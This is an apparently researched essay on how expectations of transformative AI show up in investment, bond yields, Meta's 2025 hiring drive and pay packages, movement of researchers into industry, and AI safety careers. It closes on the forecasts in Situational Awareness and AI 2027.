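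The case against a general bubble has strengthened in some ways since then. Cloud sales have accelerated, and 樊 relays the Fed's finding that share prices fell relative to expected profits over the past year because expected profits rose. But analysts may have raised their profit forecasts by extrapolating the shortage. Wang and Chen also cite controlled studies in which AI tools made writers and customer-support staff more productive, though the workers' employers may keep the gains and leave little for AI companies.

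Gary Gensler, a former chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, told CNN in November 2026 that the AI boom was "already a bubble" (Landymore, 2026, *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble*). He argued that heavy investment in a new technology always levels off and retrenches eventually. Some evidence from customers supports him. After one company reportedly spent $500 million on Anthropic's models in a month, others set tighter limits or moved some work to cheaper Chinese models. Francis cites an estimate by the consulting firm Bain that sustaining the build-out needs an AI market of $6 trillion a year by 2031, while today's uses would reach $1.2–1.8 trillion, so most of the required income would have to come from products that hardly exist yet.

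Even if investors knew they were in a bubble, they would struggle to predict when prices would fall. Wang and Chen cite research on past industry booms which found that a sharp rise in prices makes a crash more likely but does not lower average returns. An investor who accepts that finding could reasonably stay invested. A company that has borrowed on the expectation of ten years of rising demand is in a weaker position, because it may fail in the crash and miss the recovery.

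### What the forecasts changed

Models were getting larger long before anyone published a scaling law. Sarma and colleagues report that the compute used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. At fivefold a year, compute grows nearly ten-million-fold in ten years. Early on, researchers could sustain that growth by using more graphics chips for longer. But chips do not improve fivefold a year, so the growth soon required budgets that no university could afford. Scaling laws then gave laboratories a way to justify further spending.

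Scaling laws were probably most influential around 2020, when language models earned little and a forecast was the main thing a laboratory had to show. But Microsoft had already invested its first billion dollars in OpenAI six months before "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" came out that year. DeepMind's slowness to take scaling seriously is better evidence that belief mattered, since it had money and chips.

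By 2026, existing sales justify much of the spending on data centres. Microsoft has more customers than it can serve, and would presumably build more data centres even if it did not expect AGI. Expectations of much more powerful AI matter more for contracts that run past 2030, which today's sales cannot pay for. If those expectations faded, companies would probably still spend most of their 2026 budgets, but they would have trouble finding anyone to take on the later commitments.

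## What bond prices show about investors' expectations of AI

Government bond prices can help test whether investors expect transformative AI, while the size of data-centre budgets reveals little about who expects it. Most bond buyers work outside the AI industry, and the bonds pay the same whichever laboratory succeeds. In January 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that long-term interest rates would be far higher if investors expected transformative AI soon, whether they thought it would make everyone rich or kill everyone.

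### Why transformative AI should raise interest rates

A lender gives up spending now in order to spend later. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to do that, and people who expect to be dead have none. If many people save less for either reason, borrowers have to offer more to attract the savings that remain. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, build on a standard formula, which in a slightly expanded form is

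r ≈ ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²σ²

where r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), ρ is impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction and g is the expected yearly growth of consumption per person. The number γ measures how much people dislike uneven consumption. If γ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who spends twice as much, and if γ is 2 it is worth a quarter as much. The last term contains σ², the variance of growth. Uncertainty lowers the rate because cautious people save more when they can't tell how things will turn out.

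The table assumes that impatience is 1 per cent, γ is 1 and there is no uncertainty. The last column gives the price of a bond that pays $100, adjusted for inflation, in 30 years.

| What investors expect | Real interest rate | Price of the bond today |
|---|---|---|
| 2% growth | 3% | $41 |
| 10% growth | 11% | $4 |
| 2% growth and a 3% yearly chance of extinction | 6% | $17 |
| 10% growth and a 3% yearly chance of extinction | 14% | $2 |

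If γ is 2, the increase in growth from 2 to 10 per cent would raise the interest rate from 5 to 21 per cent. Greater uncertainty can cancel the effect of a smaller increase in growth. Suppose expected growth rises from 2 to 4 per cent, and the typical error in that expectation (σ) rises from 2 to 15 percentage points. With the same γ, the extra growth adds 4 points to the interest rate and the extra uncertainty subtracts about 4.4.

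A bond's yield, the yearly return from buying it and holding it until it matures, rises when its price falls. An investor who was sure of 10 per cent growth while everyone else expected 2 per cent could therefore borrow the bond, sell it for $41 and buy it back for $4 once the others came to agree. Chow and his co-authors thought that if markets were wrong about AI, investors could make at least a trillion dollars in US Treasury bonds alone.

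Actual rates were low. The 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6 per cent at the end of 2022, and in 2021 the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a rate of −2.4 per cent. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for the next 30 to 50 years or markets were badly underestimating it. They pointed out that anyone who believed in short timelines could borrow cheaply and spend the money on AI safety.

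Low yields are stronger evidence against investors being confident of transformative AI than against their giving it a small chance. A bond's price is an average of its value across the futures that investors consider possible, and the futures in which it is nearly worthless add almost nothing to that average. If investors in the example give 10 per cent growth a one-in-ten chance and otherwise expect 2 per cent, the bond costs about $37.50 and yields 3.3 per cent, compared with 3 per cent if they give transformative AI no chance. Even with a one-in-two chance, the yield is only about 5 per cent. Yields move by a few tenths of a point for many other reasons, so it would be hard to tell from them whether investors gave transformative AI a 10 per cent chance or none.

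### Whether rates follow growth in practice

The theory depends on expected growth raising interest rates, but earlier studies had found a weak link or none. Chow and colleagues attribute this to how those studies estimated inflation. They used inflation-linked bonds instead, and found that higher real yields in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Rates also rose with growth expectations in surveys of forecasters covering 89 countries. These findings come from ordinary movements of a percentage point or two, in overlapping periods. There are no data from an economy where people expected AI to produce growth of 10 per cent a year for decades.

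Researchers found almost no direct evidence of how expecting extinction affects saving, so they looked at people whose own life expectancy had changed. When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings fit the theory that people who expect extinction save less, which raises interest rates. The theory doesn't extend to lesser disasters, because someone who expects to survive a catastrophe but be poorer afterwards has a reason to save more, which lowers rates.

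Growth can also leave interest rates unchanged. If people care only about how their spending compares with their neighbours', a boom that benefits everyone equally gives them no reason to save less. The same holds if new products worth saving for keep appearing.

### Yields around model releases

Real interest rates have risen since 2020, possibly because investors have started to expect transformative AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) tests this by checking whether rates rise when there is news about AI. A revised version, published in July 2026, covers 30 release dates of major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

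Long-term yields fell around these release dates, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some Treasury bonds, and were still lower six weeks later. The decline typically began 10 to 15 trading days before a release, possibly because some outsiders had already tried the models. Yields on inflation-linked bonds followed much the same pattern.

Bond yields move constantly, so a movement around only thirty events could be due to chance. To test this, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and counted how often these produced a movement as large as the one they had found. In a second test, they kept the release dates and shifted the yield data backwards and forwards by up to 199 trading days. This allows for the possibility that laboratories time their releases in response to each other, but they had to leave out releases after early July 2025.

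They also sorted the releases by how forecasts changed around them on Metaculus, a website where people submit forecasts. The forecasts were of when a general AI system will arrive that can pass a demanding Turing test, control robots and do well on tests of knowledge. The median forecast moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around 13. The table shows the probability of a bond-market movement at least as large as the one observed if releases had no effect, corrected for the number of bonds tested.

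| Releases | Days either side | Random dates | Shifted yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 15 | 4% | 8% |
| All 30 | 30 | 13% | 15% |
| 17 that brought forecasts forward | 15 | 0.7% | 3% |
| 17 that brought forecasts forward | 30 | 4% | 12% |

The 13 releases that pushed forecasts back had no detectable effect. The result for the other 17 is fairly solid in the narrow window and weaker in the wide one, as expected, because the wide window includes more unrelated news. The result does not depend on any single release, such as GPT-4, which came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. But it is no longer statistically significant without certain pairs or trios of releases.

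Share prices give some reason to doubt that these dates brought important news about AI. Neither the S&P 500 share index nor Nvidia's shares moved unusually around them, apart from brief periods early in the window, even though Nvidia's income depends on AI far more directly than the US Treasury's does. Investors may have priced the news into Nvidia's shares earlier, or a new worry about competition may have offset good news for chip sales, but the bond result would be easier to trust if Nvidia's shares had moved too.

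Two other analyses also found falls. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) examines the neutral rate, the real interest rate that would neither stimulate nor restrain the economy. Four estimates of this rate have risen by about a percentage point from their lows in 2020 and 2021, but each fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points over the three-day periods around 26 AI releases. The bond-fund company PIMCO added up the changes in a related market rate on 43 release days and found a fall of about a full point. Unlike the neutral-rate estimates, PIMCO's rate includes the extra return that investors want for locking up their money, and the company attributes about half of the drop in long-term yields to that part. All three analyses use many of the same dates, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. Still, they make it unlikely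 that excitement about new models explains the rise in rates since 2020.

### How the reading changed

The first results, which appeared in 2025, seemed to show that investors did not believe in transformative AI. According to MIT Sloan's summary, that version covered 15 AI releases from 2023 and 2024. Bond yields fell, although the summary mistakenly says that prices did. Andrews and Farboodi attributed the fall in yields to lower expected growth, a smaller perceived chance of extreme outcomes, or both. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered its title question "No". A trade publication ran the headline *Rates investors unmoved by stories of AI bliss, or doom*.

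By July 2026 Andrews and Farboodi had concluded that investors may well take transformative AI seriously, because something about these releases moves the bond market, one of the most heavily traded in the world. Yields fell in both versions of their paper. In the meantime, other economists had proposed several reasons why good news about AI might lower yields.

### Explanations for the fall

The size of the fall in yields is hard to reconcile with the original explanation, that investors expected less growth after each release. Andrews and Farboodi estimate that, with γ at 2, an average release would have had to cut expected yearly growth by 0.049 percentage points. Over 30 releases that adds up to about 1.5 points, most of a rich country's normal growth, at a time when forecasters were mostly moving their dates for AI earlier.

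Yields would also fall if investors came to expect a lower chance of extinction or of unlimited abundance, either of which would make saving pointless. For this to explain the fall in yields, the average release would have had to cut the yearly chance of such an outcome by about 0.1 percentage points, or nearly 3 points across all the releases. But the 30-year real rate was only 1.6 per cent at the end of 2022. If 3 points of that rate had reflected the chance of these outcomes, the other terms in the formula would have had to add up to less than zero.

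Andrews and Farboodi also argue that a lower perceived risk of the world ending can't fully explain the rise in bond prices. If investors came to think the world was less likely to end before 2045, an ordinary bond and an inflation-linked bond due that year would gain value in the same proportion. But long-dated ordinary bonds gained more, which suggests that investors also expected less inflation.

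Greater uncertainty about growth would lower yields more at longer horizons, because errors in a growth rate compound. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell by about the same amount at every horizon beyond ten years, so they think this kind of uncertainty played little part. PIMCO favours an explanation based on uncertainty about jobs, in which worried workers save more and put the money into safe assets. PIMCO sells bond funds, so it has an interest in giving reasons for bonds to do well, but its explanation may still be right.

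Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that faster growth makes the government a safer borrower because tax revenue rises with the economy, while most spending does not. They cite official US estimates that if productivity grows 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly for a decade, the government loses $572 billion of revenue and saves only $43 billion on programmes such as pensions and health care. They calculate that an extra 0.1 points of growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of government debt and, if investors fully believed in it, lower yields by about 0.7 points. The fall they report around releases is 0.09 points, so growth expectations would need to rise by only a little over 0.01 points, which is far more believable than the change the original explanation needs.

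The argument depends on politicians not giving the money away, and Kung, Lustig and Paron note that tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 soon used up the surpluses of the late 1990s. Andrews and Farboodi object that if investors had come to see the US government as safer, the price of insurance against its default should have fallen, but it barely moved. However, that insurance covers only outright default, not the risk that inflation will reduce the real value of the debt.

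The last explanation concerns who gains from AI. In 2023 Chow and colleagues thought interest rates would still rise if only a small elite gained, because prices reflect investors in proportion to their wealth and the elite would want to spend early. Caleb Maresca of New York University reached the opposite result in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In his model, growth jumps from 2 to 11 per cent, yet the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that this can happen if the gains go to shareholders while the people whose demand sets the price of safe bonds expect to earn and spend less, and so save more. The disagreement is about who typically buys safe bonds and whether those buyers expect to share in the boom.

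### Open and closed models

Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to the mostly closed ones that Andrews and Farboodi had studied. His 47 models are almost evenly divided between open and closed. Over the period from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after, long-term yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points for closed models and rose by about 0.1 for open ones. Across all the models, the effect was close to zero.

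Yields fell around releases of closed models and rose around releases of open ones. This may be because closed models concentrate the gains in a few companies, making most savers more cautious, while open models spread the gains, so that savers expect to be better off. But open models might also raise rates because many more firms borrow to use them. Björkegren offers both explanations without choosing between them. He found that the rise around open releases was harder to distinguish from the general trend than the fall around closed ones, and that it did not depend on whether the open model was Chinese.

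His results weaken Andrews and Farboodi's case in one respect, because he found no meaningful difference between releases that brought Metaculus forecasts forward and releases that pushed them back. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models are open, they still saw yields fall around the releases that shortened forecasts, though with less statistical confidence. With so few events, the choice of which models count as major can change the result.

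### Saving for a share of the machines

An earlier paper, Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), suggests that belief in transformative AI could raise interest rates for a reason that Chow and his co-authors left out. In the paper's model, AI takes over all human work on the day it arrives, and the wages people used to earn go to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share of those wages depends on how much capital, such as company stock, it owns that day.

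If two households each have $100,000 of capital and one saves an extra $20,000, it will control 120/220 of the AI labour, or about 55 per cent. The other household expects this and saves an extra $20,000 too. Each ends up with half, as before, but both have given up $20,000 of spending. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma.

All this saving lowers the return on capital itself, but interest rates rise. Capital also carries a claim on future AI labour that a loan does not, so people will lend only if the interest makes up for the missing claim. If AI arrives on dates taken from Metaculus or from the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, growth is 30 per cent a year afterwards, and AI labour is shared out in proportion to capital, one-year interest rates rise to between 10 and 16 per cent. Without the competition for AI labour, they stay at about 3 per cent.

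Actual rates have been nowhere near that, so if the model is right about how people would behave, most households don't hold the beliefs it gives them. Maresca says this too, since his forecasts come from people who follow AI closely. His two papers also show that the direction of interest rates alone proves little about whether people expect transformative AI. People expect it in both papers, but rates rise to 16 per cent in one and fall nearly to zero in the other.

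### Who holds the belief, and whether it moves investment

A bond yield reflects the combined trades of millions of people, so it does not show what any particular group expects. A group that is certain of AGI by 2030 but owns little will barely affect it. Its wealthier members may prefer to buy Nvidia shares, because someone who bets against bonds can lose money for years while waiting for others to change their minds. Someone who expects extinction has even less reason to bet, because no one would survive to collect the winnings. *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, March 2026) discusses why Silicon Valley's expectations of growth had still not shown up in interest rates.

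Yields also respond to what companies are already spending. In *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, Horwich (2026) reports that investment in data centres is pushing rates up, but that weaker investment in housing is offsetting the effect for now. Data-centre investment could therefore raise yields even if investors have not changed their minds about AGI.

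The falls in yields around releases are too small to have encouraged much building. A fall of a tenth of a percentage point saves the borrower $10 million a year on a $10 billion loan, which is little for a data centre of that size. The low level of rates probably matters more. A $10 billion loan costs $300 million a year at a real rate of 3 per cent, and would cost $1.1 billion at the 11 per cent that the formula gives for 10 per cent growth. AI companies can borrow at today's rates partly because most lenders do not share the founders' forecasts. If everyone came to share them, data centres would be harder to finance unless expected profits rose enough to cover the extra interest.

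Central bankers could have a more direct effect, because they set short-term rates and have their own forecasts of AI. Christensen and Rudebusch quote Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, who modestly raised his estimate of the neutral rate because of higher productivity and expects AI to push it up further. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chairman, thinks AI will hold down costs and inflation, which would leave room for lower rates. If the Fed followed Warsh, borrowers, including the companies building AI, would get cheaper credit because of a forecast about AI.

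## Meta's 2025 hiring drive and where AI researchers go

One wealthy believer in AGI can raise the pay of AI researchers, because so few people have built the largest models, but can hardly affect the price of government bonds. In June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, who controls Meta, began hiring a team to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most intellectual work.

### What Zuckerberg said was coming

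On 30 June, Zuckerberg told his staff that "developing superintelligence is coming into sight", in a memo that Fortune (2025) printed in full. He merged Meta's AI groups into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, where a small new team would work on models meant to reach the frontier "in the next year or so". He gave the public a longer timeline in an open letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, on 30 July, the day of Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025). He wrote that Meta had begun to see glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves, and that the rest of the decade would probably be "the decisive period" for the technology.

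Meta was behind when he wrote this. Its latest models, Llama 4, had done worse than expected, critics accused it of publishing misleading test scores, and several important Llama researchers had left for competitors. A forecast that the decisive years were just beginning suited Meta, since it implied that the company could still win if it moved at once.

Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to run the new division. Zuckerberg also tried to buy the search start-up Perplexity and Safe Superintelligence, the company Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI. Both turned him down. Fortune (2025) reported that Daniel Gross, who had run Safe Superintelligence with Sutskever, joined Meta anyway, as did the investor Nat Friedman. The memo named eleven researchers, seven of whom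 had helped to build OpenAI's models. Another of the eleven, Jack Rae, had led early work at DeepMind on Gopher and on Chinchilla, whose results corrected the first scaling laws.

### What Meta paid

Meta has not confirmed the pay of any individual researcher. Sam Altman said on a podcast in June that Meta was offering many of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers who left OpenAI's Zurich office for Meta that month, called this "fake news", according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer pours cold water* (2025). Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, accused Altman of dishonesty in Entrepreneur's *Meta's Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is 'Being Dishonest'*, and said Altman was making counteroffers. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* cites a report that Bosworth described the $100 million as a total package,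 not a signing bonus.

The other large figures come from newspapers. The Star's *AI researchers are negotiating US$250mil pay packages. Just like NBA stars* (2025) describes Meta's first offer to Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had recently co-founded a start-up. He turned it down, consulted his peers, and then accepted an offer about twice as large, according to Storyboard18, an Indian business site. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, refused the largest reported offer, according to Gulf News' *Who is Andrew Tulloch?*

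| Payment | Reported amount | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| 49% of Scale AI | $14.3 billion | Within the $15.1 billion of equity investments Meta reported that quarter |
| Signing bonuses for OpenAI staff | $100 million each | Altman's claim, which Beyer and Bosworth disputed |
| Matt Deitke | $125 million over four years, then about $250 million | New York Times report, unconfirmed |
| The most senior hires | Up to $300 million over four years | Wired report, which Meta called false |
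| Andrew Tulloch | Up to $1.5 billion over six years | Wall Street Journal report; Meta called the figure "ridiculous" |

Meta confirmed that the total was large but gave no dollar figure. According to VectorShift, a software company that summarised the July call, Meta expected employee pay, including a full year of the 2025 AI hires, to be the second-largest reason for its costs to grow in 2026. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* cites packages of more than $700,000 a year for top software engineers around 2023. Deitke's reported package would average about 90 times that per year.

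### How an expected date sets a price

As an invented example, suppose 250 people in the world can do the work that decides who builds AGI. The companies employing them will divide a $250 billion prize in proportion to the work their people have done by the time AGI arrives. If AGI is four years away, these people will do 1,000 researcher-years of work, and each researcher-year is worth a thousandth of the prize, or $250 million. The last column of the table discounts for the wait at 10 per cent a year.

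| AGI arrives in | Researcher-years until then | Share of the prize per researcher-year | Worth today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1,000 | $250 million | $171 million |
| 10 years | 2,500 | $100 million | $39 million |
| 20 years | 5,000 | $50 million | $7.4 million |
| 20 years, with 1,000 researchers | 20,000 | $12.5 million | $1.9 million |

An earlier expected date for transformative AI raises researchers' pay because the payoff comes sooner and fewer people share the work. In the last row, the wait is long enough for universities to train more people.

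These figures are the most an employer should pay, and the market price can be much lower. If Meta alone expected AGI in four years and every rival expected it in twenty, Meta could hire anyone for slightly more than $7.4 million a year. Offers in the tens of millions make sense only if somebody else would pay nearly as much, or if the researcher already owns shares in a start-up that may become very valuable. A rival that matches an offer pays more for the same work. OpenAI responded by offering more stock than its competitors, letting new staff own it sooner, and paying retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million.

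High pay can also make sense without any belief about when transformative AI will arrive. Meta planned to spend between $64 billion and $72 billion on capital investment in 2025. A small team that made those data centres one per cent more useful would be worth nearly $700 million a year, even if the only result was better advertising. Fortune (2025) reported analysts' view that this was what investors cared about. So we can't tell what Zuckerberg believed from the pay or the data-centre budgets alone. His hurry is better evidence, because he hired a group of researchers within a few weeks when he could have spent years training one.

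### Refusals, departures and cuts

After Tulloch refused, Zuckerberg approached more than a dozen of the roughly 50 people at Thinking Machines. Mira Murati, its chief executive, said none had accepted (Business Today, 2025). Tulloch left for Meta that October, for what the start-up called personal reasons, according to The Decoder's *Mark Zuckerberg still seeks AI talent as Meta hires Andrew Tulloch*. By September 2026 he was leaving Meta, having waited until the company had launched its new models, according to *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026).

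Others moved faster. Two researchers returned to OpenAI within weeks of joining Meta in the summer of 2025. Luke Metz left Thinking Machines for OpenAI early in 2026 and was at Meta by August (Fried 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). When people switch this often, a company has the use of their knowledge for a year or so, and they take some of what they learn there to the next laboratory.

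Part of the plan's burden fell on staff who had not made the forecast behind it. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs in the AI division but spared the new team. Yann LeCun, the critic of language models who had led Meta's long-term AI research, left soon afterwards to start a company. *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?* (Orosz, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 managers forced engineers to label data for AI before a round of layoffs. The layoffs, in May, affected about 8,000 people. Meta (2026) reported cash flow after capital spending of $784 million for the second quarter, down from $8.5 billion a year earlier, so its managers had strong reasons to save on everything except AI. This is Van Lente's promise-requirement cycle within one company, where the person who made the promise could also impose the requirement.

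### What the laboratory produced

The new division released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 (Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark*). Three updates followed within five months. On 2 September a version of Muse Spark 1.3, available only to Meta's partners, came third on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind two models from Anthropic (24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026)). Fourteen months earlier, Zuckerberg had promised to reach the frontier in "the next year or so", so his forecast was roughly right.

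Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced a larger model in October, trained at Prometheus, a gigawatt-scale data centre. In November the company added Muse Ember, a small model for routine work. Muse Ember scored 36 on the index, compared with 44 for Muse Wonder, at about a fiftieth of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026).

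The hiring probably made a real difference to Meta, which already had plenty of money and chips when it produced Llama 4. The size of that difference is harder to judge, because Meta credits Muse Wonder's ability on unfamiliar tasks to larger and stronger base models, which owe a good deal to Prometheus.

The hiring drive probably had a smaller effect on AI as a whole. When a researcher moved from OpenAI to Meta, OpenAI lost them, and the field gained only if they did more with Meta's computers or if the pay drew new people in. But Meta's recovery did put one more competitor near the frontier.

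### From universities to companies

Researchers were moving into industry long before Meta's 2025 hiring drive. In Science in 2023, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported that about 21 per cent of new AI doctorates in North America went into industry in 2004, and almost 70 per cent in 2020. They also found that companies' hiring of AI professors had grown eightfold since 2006. Companies built 11 per cent of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96 per cent in 2021, when their models were on average 29 times the size of academic ones.

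AI researchers have moved from universities to companies partly because universities can rarely afford the computing needed to train very large models, and partly because companies pay more. The two causes are hard to separate because the same companies offer both the computing and the higher salaries. Much of the shift came before 2020, when few employers talked about AGI, so expectations about when AGI will arrive can't be the main cause. They may have made the shift harder to reverse, though, because a young professor who expects the field's most important decade to end in 2030 has an extra reason not to spend the remaining years applying for grants.

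Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin found that after AI professors left for industry, students from their universities founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them, especially when the departing professors were senior. A 2023 study of 17,000 papers on language models, led by Rajiv Movva, found that industry's share of the papers was lower in 2023 than in 2019, mainly because Google and other large companies published less.

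### Which topics gained and lost

In *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos tested whether companies were narrowing the field. They sorted AI preprints by topic and measured how evenly the work was spread across them. The variety of topics had stopped growing in the later years of their data. Companies' papers covered a narrower range than universities' and had more influence. Company researchers concentrated on deep learning that needs a lot of data and computing power, and did less work on other methods, health applications and AI ethics. These findings are correlations, and companies may simply hire people who already prefer deep learning. A field may also narrow for the good reason that one method works.

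Sara Hooker, then at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea can succeed because it suits the computers and software of its day, even if it isn't the best one. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had worked out how to train them by the 1980s, but training requires thousands of simple multiplications at once, and ordinary processors do one thing after another. Graphics chips, built for video games, can do these multiplications in parallel. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later another group did similar work with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

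The argument is hard to test, because nobody knows how well a neglected idea would have done on hardware designed for it. In 2023, Hooker and several colleagues tested part of it by measuring what researchers lose when they leave the usual hardware. They moved the standard AI programming tools from one kind of chip to another and found that some tools lost more than 40 per cent of their key functions, and that many functions that still ran were far slower. So a researcher with an unusual idea faces a penalty, though the tests don't show whether any particular idea deserved better.

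Researchers who design alternatives to the transformer adapt them to existing AI chips. Albert Gu and Tri Dao proposed one alternative, Mamba, in 2023. Their 2024 version recast its main step as the large matrix multiplications that AI chips do best, which made that step two to eight times as fast. Ideas that cannot be rewritten this way start far behind. Companies that expect scaling to continue widen the gap by ordering billions of dollars' worth of chips suited to the methods they already use. Those methods then improve faster than the alternatives, partly because of these orders.

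### Career advice for people worried about AI

People who fear AI also make plans based on when they expect AGI to arrive. 80,000 Hours, a British non-profit that gives free career advice, announced in March 2025 that it would focus on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well, partly because it thought AGI by 2030 was plausible. Its advice reaches many graduates who could choose almost any field.

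Whether a doctorate is worthwhile for an AI safety researcher can depend on when AGI arrives. Suppose a graduate can do one unit of useful safety work a year now, or spend five years training and then do two units a year. (Real doctoral students do some useful work during their training.) Training leads to more work only if AGI is more than ten years away, but few people are sure of a date. If the graduate gives equal chances to AGI in 5 years and in 30, starting now yields 17.5 units on average and the doctorate yields 25. The doctorate is better on average, even though it has an even chance of yielding nothing before AGI arrives.

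The calculation changes if work done in the short scenario matters more, for instance because fewer people will have had time to join the field. In this example, the two choices are equally good when a unit of work in the 5-year world is worth four times as much as a unit in the 30-year world. So advisers who agree about timelines can still disagree about whether someone should do a doctorate.

The number of people working on AI safety has grown quickly from a small base. Stephen McAleese estimated on LessWrong that about 400 people worked on it full-time in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a research project at Georgetown University, found that the number of AI safety papers roughly quadrupled between 2017 and 2022 but still made up only about 2 per cent of AI research. The expectation that transformative AI will arrive soon and the release of ChatGPT are both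 plausible causes of the growth.

### Whether safety recruits speed up AI

Many people who worry about the dangers of AI want to work at the leading laboratories, where the most capable models are. In 2024 Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, asked the careers advice group 80,000 Hours to take OpenAI off its job board because he no longer trusted the company. 80,000 Hours kept listing OpenAI's safety and security jobs. Those who agree with Arnold argue that skilled staff make a laboratory stronger and more respectable whatever their job title, and that drawing a salary makes it harder for them to object. Supporters of the listings respond that somebody will fill these jobs, so it is better to have a person who cares about the danger.

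Paul Christiano's work on training models from human preferences, which helped make ChatGPT pleasant to use, is the usual test case for whether this kind of research speeds up AI. In 2023 Christiano argued that it had done so only slightly, because companies would soon have found a similar method. He thought that holding it back would have led people to underestimate what models could do, and that a more sudden jump would have followed. Habryka and others replied that the method had contributed to ChatGPT's success, which had brought in a great deal of investment. The two sides disagree mainly about how long companies would have taken to find a similar method, and there is little evidence on that.

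Some safety work is also hard to tell apart from ordinary progress in AI. In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues compared scores on safety tests with models' general ability and found that more capable models scored better on many of the tests. Research that raises such a score may do little more than make the model more capable.

Safety staff can restrain a company only while it employs them. In late June 2026 Meta hired a team from the safety start-up Virtue AI, including its co-founders Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo. Meta let the team go about three months later (Gold, 2026, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*). Its spokesman blamed a clash of working styles and said the company's safety research would continue (전, 2026, *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고..."AI 안전 연구는 지속*).

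## Situational Awareness and AI 2027: forecasts written to change decisions

Mark Zuckerberg could act on his forecast because he controlled Meta's spending, but Leopold Aschenbrenner and Daniel Kokotajlo, two former OpenAI researchers, had to persuade other people to act on theirs. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that the American government would have to take charge of AGI to keep China from stealing it. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and four co-authors described how a race between the two countries could end in human extinction, and they hoped readers would help prevent that.

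### Counting powers of ten

According to The Decoder, OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak, though he disputes that account. That June he published *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), a 165-page essay. He thought it "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and he expected superintelligence by the end of the decade.

Aschenbrenner reached his forecast by extending three trends. The computing power used to train the largest models was growing about 3.2-fold a year. Better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips, contributed about another 3.2-fold a year. The two effects multiply, as Dubach (2026) points out in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, so "effective compute" was growing about tenfold a year. Over the nearly five years from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the end of 2027, that comes to roughly the 100,000-fold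 increase he expected. The third trend, which he called "unhobbling" and left off his main graph, was the removal of limitations that stop a model from using what it has learned, for instance by giving it tools.

Aschenbrenner then estimated what 100,000 times the compute would produce. He compared GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a clever high-school student, and inferred that a second jump of the same size should produce something like an expert with a doctorate. This is the weakest step in his argument, and he admits that the comparison with human intelligence is "difficult and flawed". With the exponent of 0.05 from the 2020 scaling law, 100,000 times the compute cuts a model's error by about 44 per cent, but the law doesn't relate that reduction to years of schooling.

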